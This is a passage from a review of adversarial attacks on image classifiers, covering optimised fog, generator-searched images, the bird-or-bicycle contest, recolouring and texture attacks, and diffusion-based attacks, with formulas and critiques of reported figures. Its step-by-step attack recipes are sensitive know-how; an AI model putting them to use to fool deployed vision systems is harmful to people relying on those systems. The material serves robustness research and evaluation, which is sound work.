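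DINOv2 still performs very well when no attacker chooses the distortion. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the giant version lost an average of 10.3% of its correct answers across their six families of unoptimised distortions, the smallest loss among 36 models. But the large version scored 0.0% under AutoAttack, which makes DINOv2 a particularly clear example of high average-case robustness without worst-case robustness.

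### Inconsistent figures

Several numbers in the paper conflict, in addition to the discrepancies in the human study and the training results. One table gives DINOv2 ViT-L an accuracy of 27.7% under the L∞ attack and a UA2 of 27.2%, while another gives 15.3% and 27.7%, respectively. The eight individual accuracies support a UA2 of 27.7%, and the AutoAttack experiment also reports the 15.3%. The text gives the largest ConvNeXt-V2 a UA2 of 19.1%, but its row in the main table averages 17.7%. DeepAugment and AugMix score 3.0% and 3.5% separately but only 1.8% together.

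The paper's biggest inconsistency is the UA2 of the ordinary ResNet-50, which is 1.6% in the main results but 13.2% in a table of attacks that transfer between networks. That table also includes each network's accuracy on images made to fool that network. The second figure may come from a weaker or shorter search, but the paper doesn't explain it. One caption also links good ImageNet-C scores to good results on the optimised attacks, while the text and data link them to good results on the unoptimised ones.

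The main comparison holds even if the ordinary ResNet-50's true score was 13.2%, because the search would still have cut its accuracy by three quarters relative to random distortions. But a difference of one or two points between two models on this benchmark is weak evidence unless the same team ran both with the same code.

### Attacks on networks the attacker can't inspect

ImageNet-UA assumes that the attacker has the network's weights, but Kaufmann and colleagues also tested images optimised against one network on others. Images optimised against an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced a small vision transformer's accuracy to 60.0%, compared with 69.2% under unoptimised distortions and 78.5% on clean images. Images optimised against an adversarially trained Swin-S transferred better, reducing the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.0%, compared with 56.4% under unoptimised distortions.

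A recent attack on aerial and satellite photographs reports much stronger transfer. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, introduce FogFool, which optimises a layer of artificial fog. ImageNet-UA already has a fog attack among its extras, which optimises the random numbers in the diamond-square algorithm. FogFool starts from Perlin noise instead, which it generates as follows:

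1. Lay a grid over the picture and draw a random arrow at each corner.
2. For each point, multiply each surrounding corner's arrow by the offset from that corner to the point. An arrow of (1, 0) and an offset of (0.3, 0.6) give 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.3.
3. Blend the four results smoothly, so that no seams appear between cells.
4. Add six such layers, each twice as fine and half as strong as the one before.

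The attack smooths the result, whitens it and blends it with the photograph. With C for the fog value, λ_w for the whiteness and λ_b for the strength of the blend:

F = (1 − λ_w) C + λ_w

x_adv = λ_b F + (1 − λ_b) x

If C is 0.4, λ_w is 0.5, λ_b is 0.3 and the original colour value is 0.2, then F is 0.7 and the new value is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. The optimiser uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the fog, and can target a particular wrong class.

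Zhuang and colleagues report that FogFool produced the attacker's chosen wrong class for 97.67% of images in one standard collection and 99.93% in another. On the second collection, its images also fooled networks the attacker had no access to, up to 83.74% of the time. They attribute this to the broad, smooth structure of fog, which disturbs features that many networks share. Fog also survived JPEG compression and filtering better than pixel noise did, probably because compression and filtering mainly remove fine detail.

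Fog could plausibly appear in a satellite photograph, more obviously than polygons or wood grain could in any image. But some of the transfer may come from the fog itself, because thick enough fog lowers any classifier's accuracy, as random polygons lowered the ResNet-50's. Comparing optimised fog with random fog of the same density would show how much the optimisation contributes. Density also affects whether the label still applies, since fog that hides a harbour from the classifier may hide it from people too.

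## Adversarial images with no original photograph

An altered photograph can keep the original's label, although that label may no longer be correct, but people have to label an image made from scratch. Two projects from 2018 did not require attacks to start from a photograph. In one, an optimiser searches an image generator's output for pictures that a classifier mislabels. The other proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle.

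### Searching a generator for errors

Song and colleagues built their attack on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator scores how real an image looks, and the generator learns to produce images that score well. They used a variant called the AC-GAN, in which the generator also takes a class as input and an auxiliary classifier checks that the image shows that class. For the class "3", a well-trained generator produces a different 3 for each new z.

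The attack keeps the trained generator fixed and searches for a z whose picture shows one class but gets the label of another. Suppose the picture should show a 3 and the attacker wants the answer "5". Write x for the generated image, f for the target classifier's probabilities and c for the auxiliary classifier's. The search minimises

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The three terms are:

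- L₀ = −log f(5 | x), which is small when the target classifier gives "5" a high probability. Without this term, the search would have no reason to leave the ordinary 3s that the classifier gets right.
- L₁ = the average over the entries of z of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), where z⁰ is a random starting point. Each entry can move by ε at no cost, and any further movement adds a penalty. Without this term, every search might end at the same image.
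- L₂ = −log c(3 | x), which is small when the auxiliary classifier still reads the picture as a 3. Without this term, the search could succeed by drawing a real 5.

For example, suppose one candidate image gets a probability of 0.90 for "5" from the target classifier and 0.95 for "3" from the auxiliary classifier, while another gets 0.99 and 0.05. The second image has probably turned into a 5. Its L₀ is lower, 0.01 compared with 0.11, but its L₂ is 3.00 compared with 0.05. If λ₂ is 1 and both images are equally close to z⁰, the first has the lower total loss.

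Song and colleagues argue that a suitable z should exist near the starting point for the same reason that small pixel changes can fool a classifier. If the classifier's score responds roughly linearly to z, moving every entry by ε in the helpful direction changes the score by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. With 100 entries, an average absolute slope of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the score changes by about 5, even though each entry moves by only 0.1.

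A second version of the attack adds a small amount of pixel noise to the generated image and optimises the noise together with z. Replacing the generator with a list of test images makes this version much like PGD.

### Labels from five workers

The auxiliary classifier is also a neural network, so the search can fool it. Song and colleagues assume that its errors are largely unrelated to the target classifier's, but they take the final label from a majority vote of five paid workers. On ordinary MNIST digits, that vote matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time.

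The experiments used three datasets: MNIST, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrities' faces, which the classifier sorts into women and men). CIFAR-10 was left out because its classes are more ambiguous to the workers who labelled the images. The generated faces belong to no real person, so the workers' vote on whether a face was a woman's or a man's could not be checked against facts about anyone.

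The table shows the results against adversarially trained classifiers. The MNIST network is the one by Mądry and colleagues.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success of norm-bounded attack | Success of generated images | Success with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

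Success rates for norm-bounded attacks and generated images measure different things. A norm-bounded attack succeeds when it makes the classifier mislabel a test image. For generated images, the sample contains only pictures that the classifier already assigns to the wrong class, and the success rate is the share that people assign to the intended class. Searches that never fooled the classifier are left out of the sample, so they don't lower the rate. The 85.2% therefore means that about 85 in 100 apparent errors were real.

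Images that fooled one network often failed to fool others. Song and colleagues took the images that fooled Mądry's MNIST network and kept only those whose labels workers had confirmed. A network with the same design but ordinary training classified 95.1% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% of normal digits. This supports the workers' labels, since a network not used in the search mostly gave the same labels. It also suggests that many of the errors were specific to the adversarially trained network. Images with added noise transferred better, reducing the ordinary network's accuracy to 78.3% and that of a certified network from 98.2% to 63.0%.

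### Why the certificates remain true

The same study attacked two MNIST classifiers certified against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Workers confirmed 86.6% of the images generated to attack a classifier by Raghunathan and colleagues, and 88.8% for one by Kolter and Wong. The rates were much lower for images meant to show a 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%, perhaps because one extra stroke can turn a 1 into a 7 or a 4.

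Kolter and Wong's certificate covers 94.2% of the MNIST test digits, so a norm-bounded attacker can succeed on at most 5.8% of them. The generated images' 88.8% success rate doesn't contradict this, because the proof applies only to images close to particular digits, and the generated images lie elsewhere. Song and colleagues write that they attacked the defence under a different threat model and did not break it.

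In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) picked ten digits from their own generator that looked similar to MNIST digits and compared them with every training image. Even the nearest match had a pixel that differed by 0.838, more than eight times the certified limit.

One could also compute a certificate for a generated digit, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier's label is correct. If the classifier labels a generated 3 as "5", the certificate could prove only that it also labels all nearby images "5".

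An appendix by Brown and colleagues estimates the share of all possible images that lie within an L∞ distance of 16/255 from at least one of 40,152 ImageNet test images. With 229 × 229 pixels, 256 possible values per pixel and 32 allowed values around each original, the share is at most

40,152 × (32/256)^(229²) ≈ 1 in 10^47,354

The paper's figure of 1 in 10^4,494 apparently contains an arithmetic error, and the formula counts one value per pixel instead of three. With or without corrections, the estimate shows that norm-bounded tests cover almost none of the possible inputs. But almost all possible inputs are meaningless static, so the estimate doesn't show how many recognisable pictures the tests leave out.

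People could often tell that the generated digits were not real. Workers saw a generated digit next to a real one and had to pick the generated one, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right 76.8% of the time for images made against Raghunathan's classifier and 78.2% for those made against Kolter and Wong's. PGD needed perturbation limits of 0.31 and 0.2 to fool the two classifiers about as often as the generated digits did. Workers spotted the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, so the generated digits were more realistic than these heavily perturbed ones.

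### Retraining the generator

Dunn and colleagues found that training a classifier on the generated images quickly stopped Song's attack. The generator in that attack never changes, so once the classifier correctly labels most of the images the generator can produce, the search finds few that still fool it.

Their own attack changes the generator's weights by further training an already trained GAN, with the added goal of producing images that the target classifier gets wrong. When they trained a new GAN on both goals, the gradients of the two losses became nearly opposite and image quality fell. Starting from a trained GAN reduced this conflict.

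They also changed how the two losses combine. The attack loss l is the logit of the intended class minus the largest other logit, so it is negative when the classifier is wrong. They transform both losses with

s(l) = 1 + eˡ if l ≤ 0, and 2 + l otherwise

and multiply the results. If the intended class leads by 3, s is 5. At a tie it is 2, and if another class leads by 3 it is about 1.05. Once an image fools the classifier, making the error more extreme brings almost no further reward, so training can concentrate on realism. Finally, they use this combined loss only in a random share of training steps and the ordinary GAN loss in the rest.

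On MNIST, workers confirmed the intended label for 80% of the images that fooled Kolter and Wong's classifier. Without the additional training, the GAN produced far fewer images that fooled the classifier, and workers confirmed the intended label for only 66% of those. In a separate test, workers had to find the one generated digit among ten. They missed it 50% of the time, whereas they would miss a perfectly realistic digit 90% of the time.

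Dunn and colleagues then repeatedly retrained the generator to fool the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. After 30 rounds, more than 80% of the retrained generator's images still fooled the classifier. They suggest that an unrestricted generator is unlikely to run out of new errors to find. But people labelled images only from the earlier experiments, so some images in later rounds may no longer have shown the intended digit.

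The same caution applies even more strongly to their ImageNet attack. They retrained BigGAN, a large generator of ImageNet pictures, against ResNet-152. Within 40 training steps, the classifier's label differed from the intended class for more than 99% of the images. Producing a particular wrong label, such as "slug" or "church", was harder. After about 100 steps, this typically worked for just over 10% of the images.

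Image quality fell sharply. The Inception Score, which is higher for varied pictures that a standard classifier labels with high confidence, typically dropped from 70 to about 12. Some of the drop may be due to errors that the scoring classifier shares with ResNet-152. But the study reports no human labels for the ImageNet pictures, so the share of real errors could be well below 99%. The attack shows that the method can run at ImageNet scale, but not how many of its pictures are adversarial examples.

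### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed letting the attacker use any method. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggests photographing birds, rendering them in 3D, editing pictures together or using a generative model. The defender submits a classifier that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. A single confident mistake, meaning an answer of "bicycle" for an unambiguous bird or the reverse, defeats the defence.

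An attacker could submit an ambiguous picture, such as a bird riding a bicycle. The rules therefore require unanimous agreement among at least three human judges. Each must answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, and be confident that no other judge would disagree. The object must also fill at least half of the picture, with no part cut off or covered. It can't be a toy or a painting, though a photorealistic rendering is allowed. These conditions protect the true label, but they also exclude some images that everyone would recognise, such as a bird partly hidden by a branch, so the attacks are less unrestricted than the name suggests.

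A defender could cheat by building a model that always abstained, since it would never make a mistake. To prevent this, the rules require each model to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of clean photographs. The organisers keep this set private because a defender who had it could build a model that recognised those photographs and abstained on everything else.

Defenders must also publish the trained weights and readable source code, including the training code, so that a model can't withstand attacks just because attackers can't inspect it. The model must process at least one image per minute on a standard graphics processor, which prevents defenders from blocking attacks by making it extremely slow. A new defence must withstand every adversarial image from earlier rounds.

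A defence may remain unbroken because nobody has tried to break it. To encourage attacks, the organisers planned to "stake" promising defences by offering a small prize for breaking each one. The first staked defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money. Before that money was paid, a review board would recheck the images that the judges had rejected, in case one was a valid attack.

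### What abstention can and can't do

The simplest way for a classifier to abstain is to answer only when its top probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. This could exclude 15% of clean photographs and still meet the 80% rule. The threshold stops an attack that raises a bird's "bicycle" probability only to 0.55, but an attacker with the weights can continue the search until the probability reaches 0.99. Brown and colleagues note that classifiers often give high confidence to blatant errors, so a threshold on ordinary confidence isn't enough.

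The rules let defenders abstain by any method and on any number of attacked images. For example, a separate detector might reject images that don't look like the training photographs. The attacker would then need an image that fools both the classifier and the detector, which is harder if the two respond to different features. But the attacker has the detector's code and can use it to search for such an image.

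Abstaining also carries no penalty in the contest, which is seldom true elsewhere. A home assistant that can't identify the recipient of a message can ask, but a car that can't identify an object still has to brake or drive on. The illegal streamer described by Gilmer and colleagues benefits as much from a filter that abstains as from one that errs, unless somebody reviews the undecided videos.

### Is "any image" too hard a target?

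In 2018, researchers had made little progress even against tiny pixel changes, and defences against those changes didn't stop small rotations. Brown and colleagues still argue that robustness to every possible image is a tractable problem if the task has two unambiguous classes and the model can abstain. They concede that a model without confident mistakes may be possible only for unambiguous tasks.

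"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" avoids the labelling problem that affects ImageNet by using birds and bicycles as its classes. People can do the task, so a solution is possible in principle. A defence can abstain, so it needs to recognise only ordinary birds and bicycles, as long as it reliably rejects everything else.

Even so, the standard is much stricter than in any accuracy test. If a classifier makes a confident mistake on one in 100,000 valid bird photographs without any attack, an attacker with a million such photographs would expect to find ten mistakes. To have an even chance of making no confident mistakes on any of the million, the classifier would need an error rate below about one in 1.4 million. The limit of ten submissions per team per day hardly matters, because attackers can first test their photographs on their own copy of the model.

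The reply is therefore convincing that the contest is well defined, but less convincing that anyone could win it soon. The contest's task is also much easier than ImageNet, where the finer distinctions between classes might force a model to abstain on many clean photographs to avoid confident mistakes.

### The warm-up and what followed

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted somebody to beat three fixed attacks:

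- The SPSA attack produced 1,000 images within an L∞ limit. It estimates the gradient from the model's outputs for slightly different inputs.
- The Boundary attack produced 100 images within an L2 limit. It uses only the model's final answers and moves along the border between the classes.
- The spatial attack produced 1,000 images by trying a grid of shifts and rotations.

The warm-up's three attacks (spatial, SPSA and Boundary) all start from photographs, so it didn't test images that have no original. Brown and colleagues also expected defenders to find tricks that work against these particular attacks, and published one. It adds random noise to the image and returns only 0 or 1 for each class instead of a probability. The noise keeps shifting the decision boundary that the Boundary attack follows, and the rounded outputs leave SPSA with no gradient to estimate. The trick doesn't stop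 the spatial attack, which tries every position on its grid.

The leaderboard kept by Brown and colleagues lists accuracy at 80% coverage, which normally means accuracy on the 80% of images where the model's confidence is highest. The leaderboard also includes a test on common corruptions.

| Model | Date | Clean | Corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
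| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |

The ImageNet-trained ResNet classifies 99.2% of images correctly under corruptions but only 1.6% under the SPSA attack, so an adversarial search can fool an ordinary network even when the two classes are very distinct.

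The top entry came from Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato. Its name matches a method that *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, by Qin, Martens and colleagues, introduced for norm-bounded perturbations. The method trains a network so that its loss changes almost linearly near each training image, which makes small attacks easier to resist without many PGD steps. The entry's perfect score is impressive for the warm-up, but 100 images without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% on such images (at 95% confidence), and a single error would have lost the real contest.

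In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were verifying this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms' index page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. As of December 2025, the last change to the code was on 17 September 2020. There appears to be no public record that the open contest began or that anyone won its main prize. It seems nobody has tested under its rules whether abstention and two simple classes make the problem solvable.

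*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a contest on TianChi, Alibaba's platform for data science competitions, that allowed large and visible changes to images. But attackers were given ImageNet photographs to modify, so each adversarial image still had a labeled original.

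## Recolouring and regenerating real photographs

Many unrestricted attacks start from a photograph and change something people can name, such as its colours or textures. They range from shifting every colour by the same amount to turning the photograph partly into noise and rebuilding it with an image generator. None of these attacks limits how much a pixel's value may change, but most limit something else, such as the numbers in a colour formula or the compressed code from which the generator rebuilds the picture.

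### Shifting every colour by the same amount

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, describe each pixel by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which runs from 0 (red) through green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation is how colourful the pixel is, and value is the largest of its red, green and blue components. Their attack, SemAdv, adds one number to every hue in the picture and another to every saturation:

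new hue = (hue + δ_H) mod 1

new saturation = saturation + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1

new value = old value

Suppose a pixel on a red car has red 0.8, green 0.2 and blue 0.2. Its hue is 0, its value is 0.8 and its saturation is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. Moving the hue a third of the way round the wheel turns the pixel green, with red 0.2, green 0.8 and blue 0.2. Two of the three components have changed by 0.6, or 153 of the 255 steps in an image file, which is 19 times the 8/255 limit and 38 times the 4/255 limit. If the car fills a quarter of a 224 × 224 picture, recolouring it alone gives an L2 distance of about 95, nearly eight times the maximum under the 8/255 limit. To stay within that limit, an attacker could change this pixel's hue only by less than 1% of the wheel.

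The attack relies on people's "shape bias", their tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour, so that a recoloured image keeps its label. This is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose classes include ships, trucks and horses, but less so for ImageNet's lemons and oranges, which people tell apart largely by colour. Keeping the value fixed should preserve outlines, but a large hue shift can still change which areas of a picture look light or dark, because pure yellow looks far lighter than pure blue even though both have a value of 1.

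The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts and stops at the first that makes the classifier mislabel the image. It starts with no change in saturation and gradually allows larger changes, because very grey or very garish pictures look less natural. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Random guessing works well with only two settings to search, but not in ImageNet-UA, where an attack may have thousands.

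A single random hue shift fooled a VGG16 network on just over 14% of CIFAR-10 images, and the full search cut the network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%, so training against tiny pixel changes gave it almost no protection against large uniform ones.

Hosseini and Poovendran claim that the images look natural, but they support this with sample pictures rather than ratings. A colour shift that turns a red car green also turns green grass blue, which people would notice.

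### Misleading a colourisation network

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) presents cAdv, an attack that recolours photographs using a colourisation network, a neural network that adds colour to grey photographs. The network receives the lightness of every pixel, a few colour hints and a mask that marks where the hints are. cAdv leaves the lightness unchanged, which preserves the shapes. It follows the classifier's gradient to adjust the hints and the mask until the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants. Because the network learned from real photographs, it tends to produce plausible colours for each part of the picture that stop at the edges of objects.

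cAdv uses the network's uncertainty to tell things with an obvious colour from things without one. For each pixel, the network gives a probability to every possible colour, and the entropy of those probabilities measures its uncertainty. A road pixel with a 90% chance of being grey and a 10% chance of being brown has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, while an umbrella pixel equally likely to be any of eight colours has an entropy of 3 bits. cAdv sorts the picture into eight groups of similar colour and takes its starting hints from the true colours of the groups with the lowest entropy, so the road tends to stay grey while the umbrella changes colour.

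The hints act as a soft limit on the attack, which has no norm bound. Taking hints from more groups keeps the picture closer to the original and makes the attack easier to block. Giving the network 500 hints instead of 50 often made the colours less realistic, because fooling the classifier then required colours that conflicted with the hints.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the colourisation network's weights, which leaves colour almost unconstrained. The results look unrealistic, but they suggest what classifiers respond to. The optimiser turned the grey road blue to make a classifier label a car "tench", a kind of fish, and gave pictures a green tint to get the label "golf cart".

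With access to the classifier's weights, cAdv made it predict the chosen wrong class for more than 99% of pictures from ten ImageNet classes. cAdv images made against a ResNet-50 also fooled a DenseNet-121 28.6% of the time and a VGG-19 31.0% of the time. Images from a standard iterative pixel attack fooled them 17.3% and 13.0% of the time, respectively.

JPEG compression removed much of the pixel attack's effect but less of cAdv's, leaving success rates of 12.7% and 42.6%. This is consistent with cAdv's colours varying smoothly. Most of the cAdv images didn't transfer to an ordinary ResNet-152, which misclassified 14.1% of them. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 misclassified 12.5%, so adversarial training added almost no protection.

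### Borrowing a texture

The same study introduced tAdv, which gives a photograph some of the texture of another picture. It measures texture with Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of a network's features occur together. If a "stripes" feature has strengths 2, 0 and 1 at three positions and an "orange" feature has strengths 3, 1 and 0, their entry in the matrix is 2×3 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 6. Shuffling the positions doesn't change the sum, so the matrix describes texture but not shape. tAdv pairs features from neighbouring layers of the network, which gave more natural results than pairing features within one layer.

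The optimiser changes the pixels directly to reduce

α × (difference in texture) + β × (loss for the target class)

Ordinary style transfer also has a term that preserves the content of the picture. tAdv omits this term and has no norm limit. It limits the change by stopping after a small number of steps, before the photograph starts to look like a painting.

The choice of texture also affects how visible the changes are. Texture from a random picture left obvious marks, texture from a random picture of the target class left fewer, and texture from the picture in that class most similar to the photograph left the fewest. But using the target class adds part of the wrong class to the image, so the original label may no longer fit. A beacon with a little of a nautilus shell's texture is still a beacon, but the original label is harder to defend for classes that people recognise mainly by their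 surface.

Texture alone may be enough to fool the classifier. With β set to zero, which removes the loss for the target class, a texture weight of 500 still produced the target class 99.6% of the time. The paper gives the same figure for a small positive β, so the result at zero may be a copying error. A clear effect at zero would be strong evidence that these networks classify largely by texture.

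### What paid workers chose

Bhattad and colleagues showed online workers an altered and an unaltered image for three seconds and asked which was realistic. Workers who cannot tell the two apart would choose the altered image half the time. The second column gives the average L∞ distance from the original. For the colour attack, this is 14 to 16 times the 8/255 limit.

| Attack | Average L∞ distance | Altered image chosen |
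|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, small | 13/255 | 49.7% |
| Pixel attack, enlarged | 88/255 | 33.2% |
| cAdv, hints from four colour groups | 114/255 | 47.3% |
| cAdv, hints from two colour groups | 125/255 | 43.7% |
| tAdv, light texture | 50/255 | 43.3% |

Smooth recolouring clearly disturbs people less than pixel noise of similar size, but the claim that cAdv images are nearly indistinguishable from real ones is less well supported. Workers chose altered merganser ducks as more realistic 65% of the time and altered photocopiers 30% of the time. The small pixel attack produced the same pattern, with 75% and 27%. The pairs apparently mixed subjects, since people would have little reason to prefer an altered duck to its own original so often. The answers therefore partly reflect which subjects people find realistic. Workers also never said what the pictures showed, so the study doesn't check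 whether the original labels still fit the altered images.

### Colours taken from real scenes

Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, made more direct use of what is in the picture by changing the colours of different regions within ranges that people see as natural. They had to decide which regions people are sensitive to, and chose sky, water, plants and people. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, replaced this judgement with a library of colours from real scenes, which holds 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object or surface.

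Natural Color Fool (NCF) works as follows:

1. A segmentation network labels the regions of the photograph, such as car and mountain.
2. The attack draws a colour distribution from the library for each region and combines them, weighted by area, into one target for the whole picture.
3. It computes a 3 × 3 matrix T that gives the photograph the average colour and spread of colours of the target.
4. It repeats this for many random targets and keeps the one that comes closest to fooling a classifier the attacker can inspect.
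5. It then follows that classifier's gradient to adjust the matrix slightly.

It runs the whole search several times and keeps the best result. The recolouring formula is

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

where x is a pixel's colour, μ the average colour of the photograph and μ_H that of the target. With lightness alone, the matrix is a single number. If the photograph has an average lightness of 40 and a spread of 10, and the target has 60 and 20, then T = 2, and a pixel with a lightness of 45 moves to 2 × (45 − 40) + 60 = 70.

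Step 5 reintroduces a norm bound, since no entry of T may change by more than 0.2. Its effect on a pixel depends on how far the pixel is from the average colour. If the three colour coordinates differ from the average by 50, 30 and 20 units, the adjustment can move the new lightness by up to 0.2 × (50 + 30 + 20) = 20 units, a fifth of the whole range. The larger recolouring in steps 2 to 4 is limited only by the contents of the library.

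The library also doesn't guarantee that each object gets a realistic colour. Its realistic colours for each region affect only the overall target, and the formula applies the same matrix to every pixel. A green car and a green hedge therefore get the same new colour, even if hedges never have that colour.

Yuan and colleagues aimed to fool networks that the attacker can't inspect. Their images made against a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-19 72.1% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the hue and saturation shift and 40.8% for cAdv. Their average over all such pairs of networks was 54.5%. These rates include pictures that the networks got wrong before any attack, which made up 6% to 19% of the total, depending on the network.

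Defences designed for pixel noise did poorly. Compressing the images as JPEGs raised NCF's success against VGG-19 from 57.7% to 62.6%. Yuan and colleagues found that such defences leave the new colours alone but blur details the classifier needs, such as an egret's feathers. Converting the pictures to grey, the simplest defence against a colour attack, lowered VGG-19's error rate under attack to 37.9% but raised its error rate on unaltered pictures from 11.4% to 26.7%.

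The paper calls the images imperceptible to humans, based on selected pictures and automatic quality scores from NIMA, a network that predicts how people would rate a photograph. The originals scored 5.03 for technical quality and the NCF images scored 4.94. These scores don't show that people would fail to notice the edit, because a sharp, well-lit photograph of a purple dog can have high technical quality.

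### Diffusion models and how to run them backwards

Newer attacks rebuild the photograph with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes a photograph x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

As the step t increases, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the photograph gradually disappears. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy result. Suppose ᾱₜ is 0.64, a value in the photograph is 0.5 and its noise ε is −1. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the network correctly predicts −1, the original value can be recovered as (−0.2 + 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

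Several attacks use Stable Diffusion, which works on a latent code, a compressed version of the picture that another network turns back into pixels. A text prompt guides the image it generates. DDIM, one way of removing the noise, involves no further randomness, so the same noisy code always leads to the same picture. Running DDIM backwards, known as inversion, turns a real photograph into a noisy code from which the model can closely rebuild it. An attacker can change the code before the model rebuilds the picture.

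### DiffAttack

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which does exactly this. It inverts the photograph only part of the way, so that the layout survives, and then adjusts the noisy code to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

- **Attack.** This term falls as a classifier the attacker can inspect becomes more wrong about the rebuilt picture.
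- **Transfer.** The diffusion model has internal maps that show which parts of the picture it connects with a word in the prompt. This term is the variance of the map for the class name. If four regions have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.07, and if all four have 0.25, it is zero. Minimising it stops the model from connecting the word "dog" with the dog, in the hope that other networks will also miss it.
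- **Structure.** Other maps record which parts of the picture resemble each other. This term is the squared L2 distance between the maps for the altered code and those for the unaltered one.

The structure term is a penalty based on a norm on internal maps, so it sets no fixed limit. The length of the search restricts changes more tightly. Each of the 30 steps moves an entry of the code by at most about 0.01, so no entry can move much more than 0.3.

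The next table shows results for 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs attacked using a ResNet-50. The last column gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from the ImageNet validation set, where lower is closer.

| Attack | Average accuracy of ten other networks | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 57.8 |
| Best pixel attack tested (S²I-FGSM) | 40.9% | 79.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.8% | 70.9 |
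| Small changes in perceptual colour (PerC-AL) | 86.8% | 58.2 |
| DiffAttack | 39.2% | 62.6 |

DiffAttack transfers about as well as the best pixel attack here and changes the image statistics much less. But in the main comparison it had the best transfer for only four of the six networks used to make the images. When Inception-v3 was used, the other networks' accuracy was 65.4% on DiffAttack's images and 58.4% on those from a simpler pixel attack. NCF looks less impressive here than in its own paper, which compared it only with other colour attacks.

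Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of their design separately. The transfer term, the most original part, lowered the other networks' accuracy by only about one point. Inversion depth had the largest effect on how the pictures looked. Halving it reduced the FID from 97.9 to 66.7, and the structure term and a more accurate reconstruction lowered the FID further to 62.3.

They expected DiffAttack to survive defences that remove noise, because the altered code has already passed through a denoiser. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, restored 13.9 points of an Inception-v3's accuracy against DiffAttack and 38.4 points against an ordinary pixel attack. It restored 14.8 points against NCF, so large, smooth changes can resist this defence even when the attack doesn't use a diffusion model.

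The evidence for realism consists of automatic scores and selected pictures. FID is computed over a whole collection of images, so it can't show whether people would notice a strange detail in any single photograph.

### Limits on the latent code

Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA), also from 2023, searches a latent code too, but changes it only within an Lp limit. Fazlija and colleagues, whose definition includes such attacks, argue that the limit keeps the picture close to the kind of image the generator has learned to produce, rather than to the original pixels. They add that the drawbacks of these limits need more study.

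One drawback is that a small change in the latent code can cause a large change in the picture. *SCA* (2024) tested ACA and reported a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11.0 decibels between ACA's images and the originals. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this ratio is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so 11.0 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 0.28, or 72 of 255 steps. An earlier attack could produce a difference this large by recolouring, but ACA's images also had a low structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals, at 0.51. Both figures come from a paper that proposes a rival method.

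*SCA* attributes part of the problem to inversion, which finds the photograph's code only approximately. It uses a different kind of inversion, based on a form of diffusion that adds fresh noise at each step. It also warns that giving the search a second goal besides fooling the classifier makes the optimisation harder and the attack weaker.

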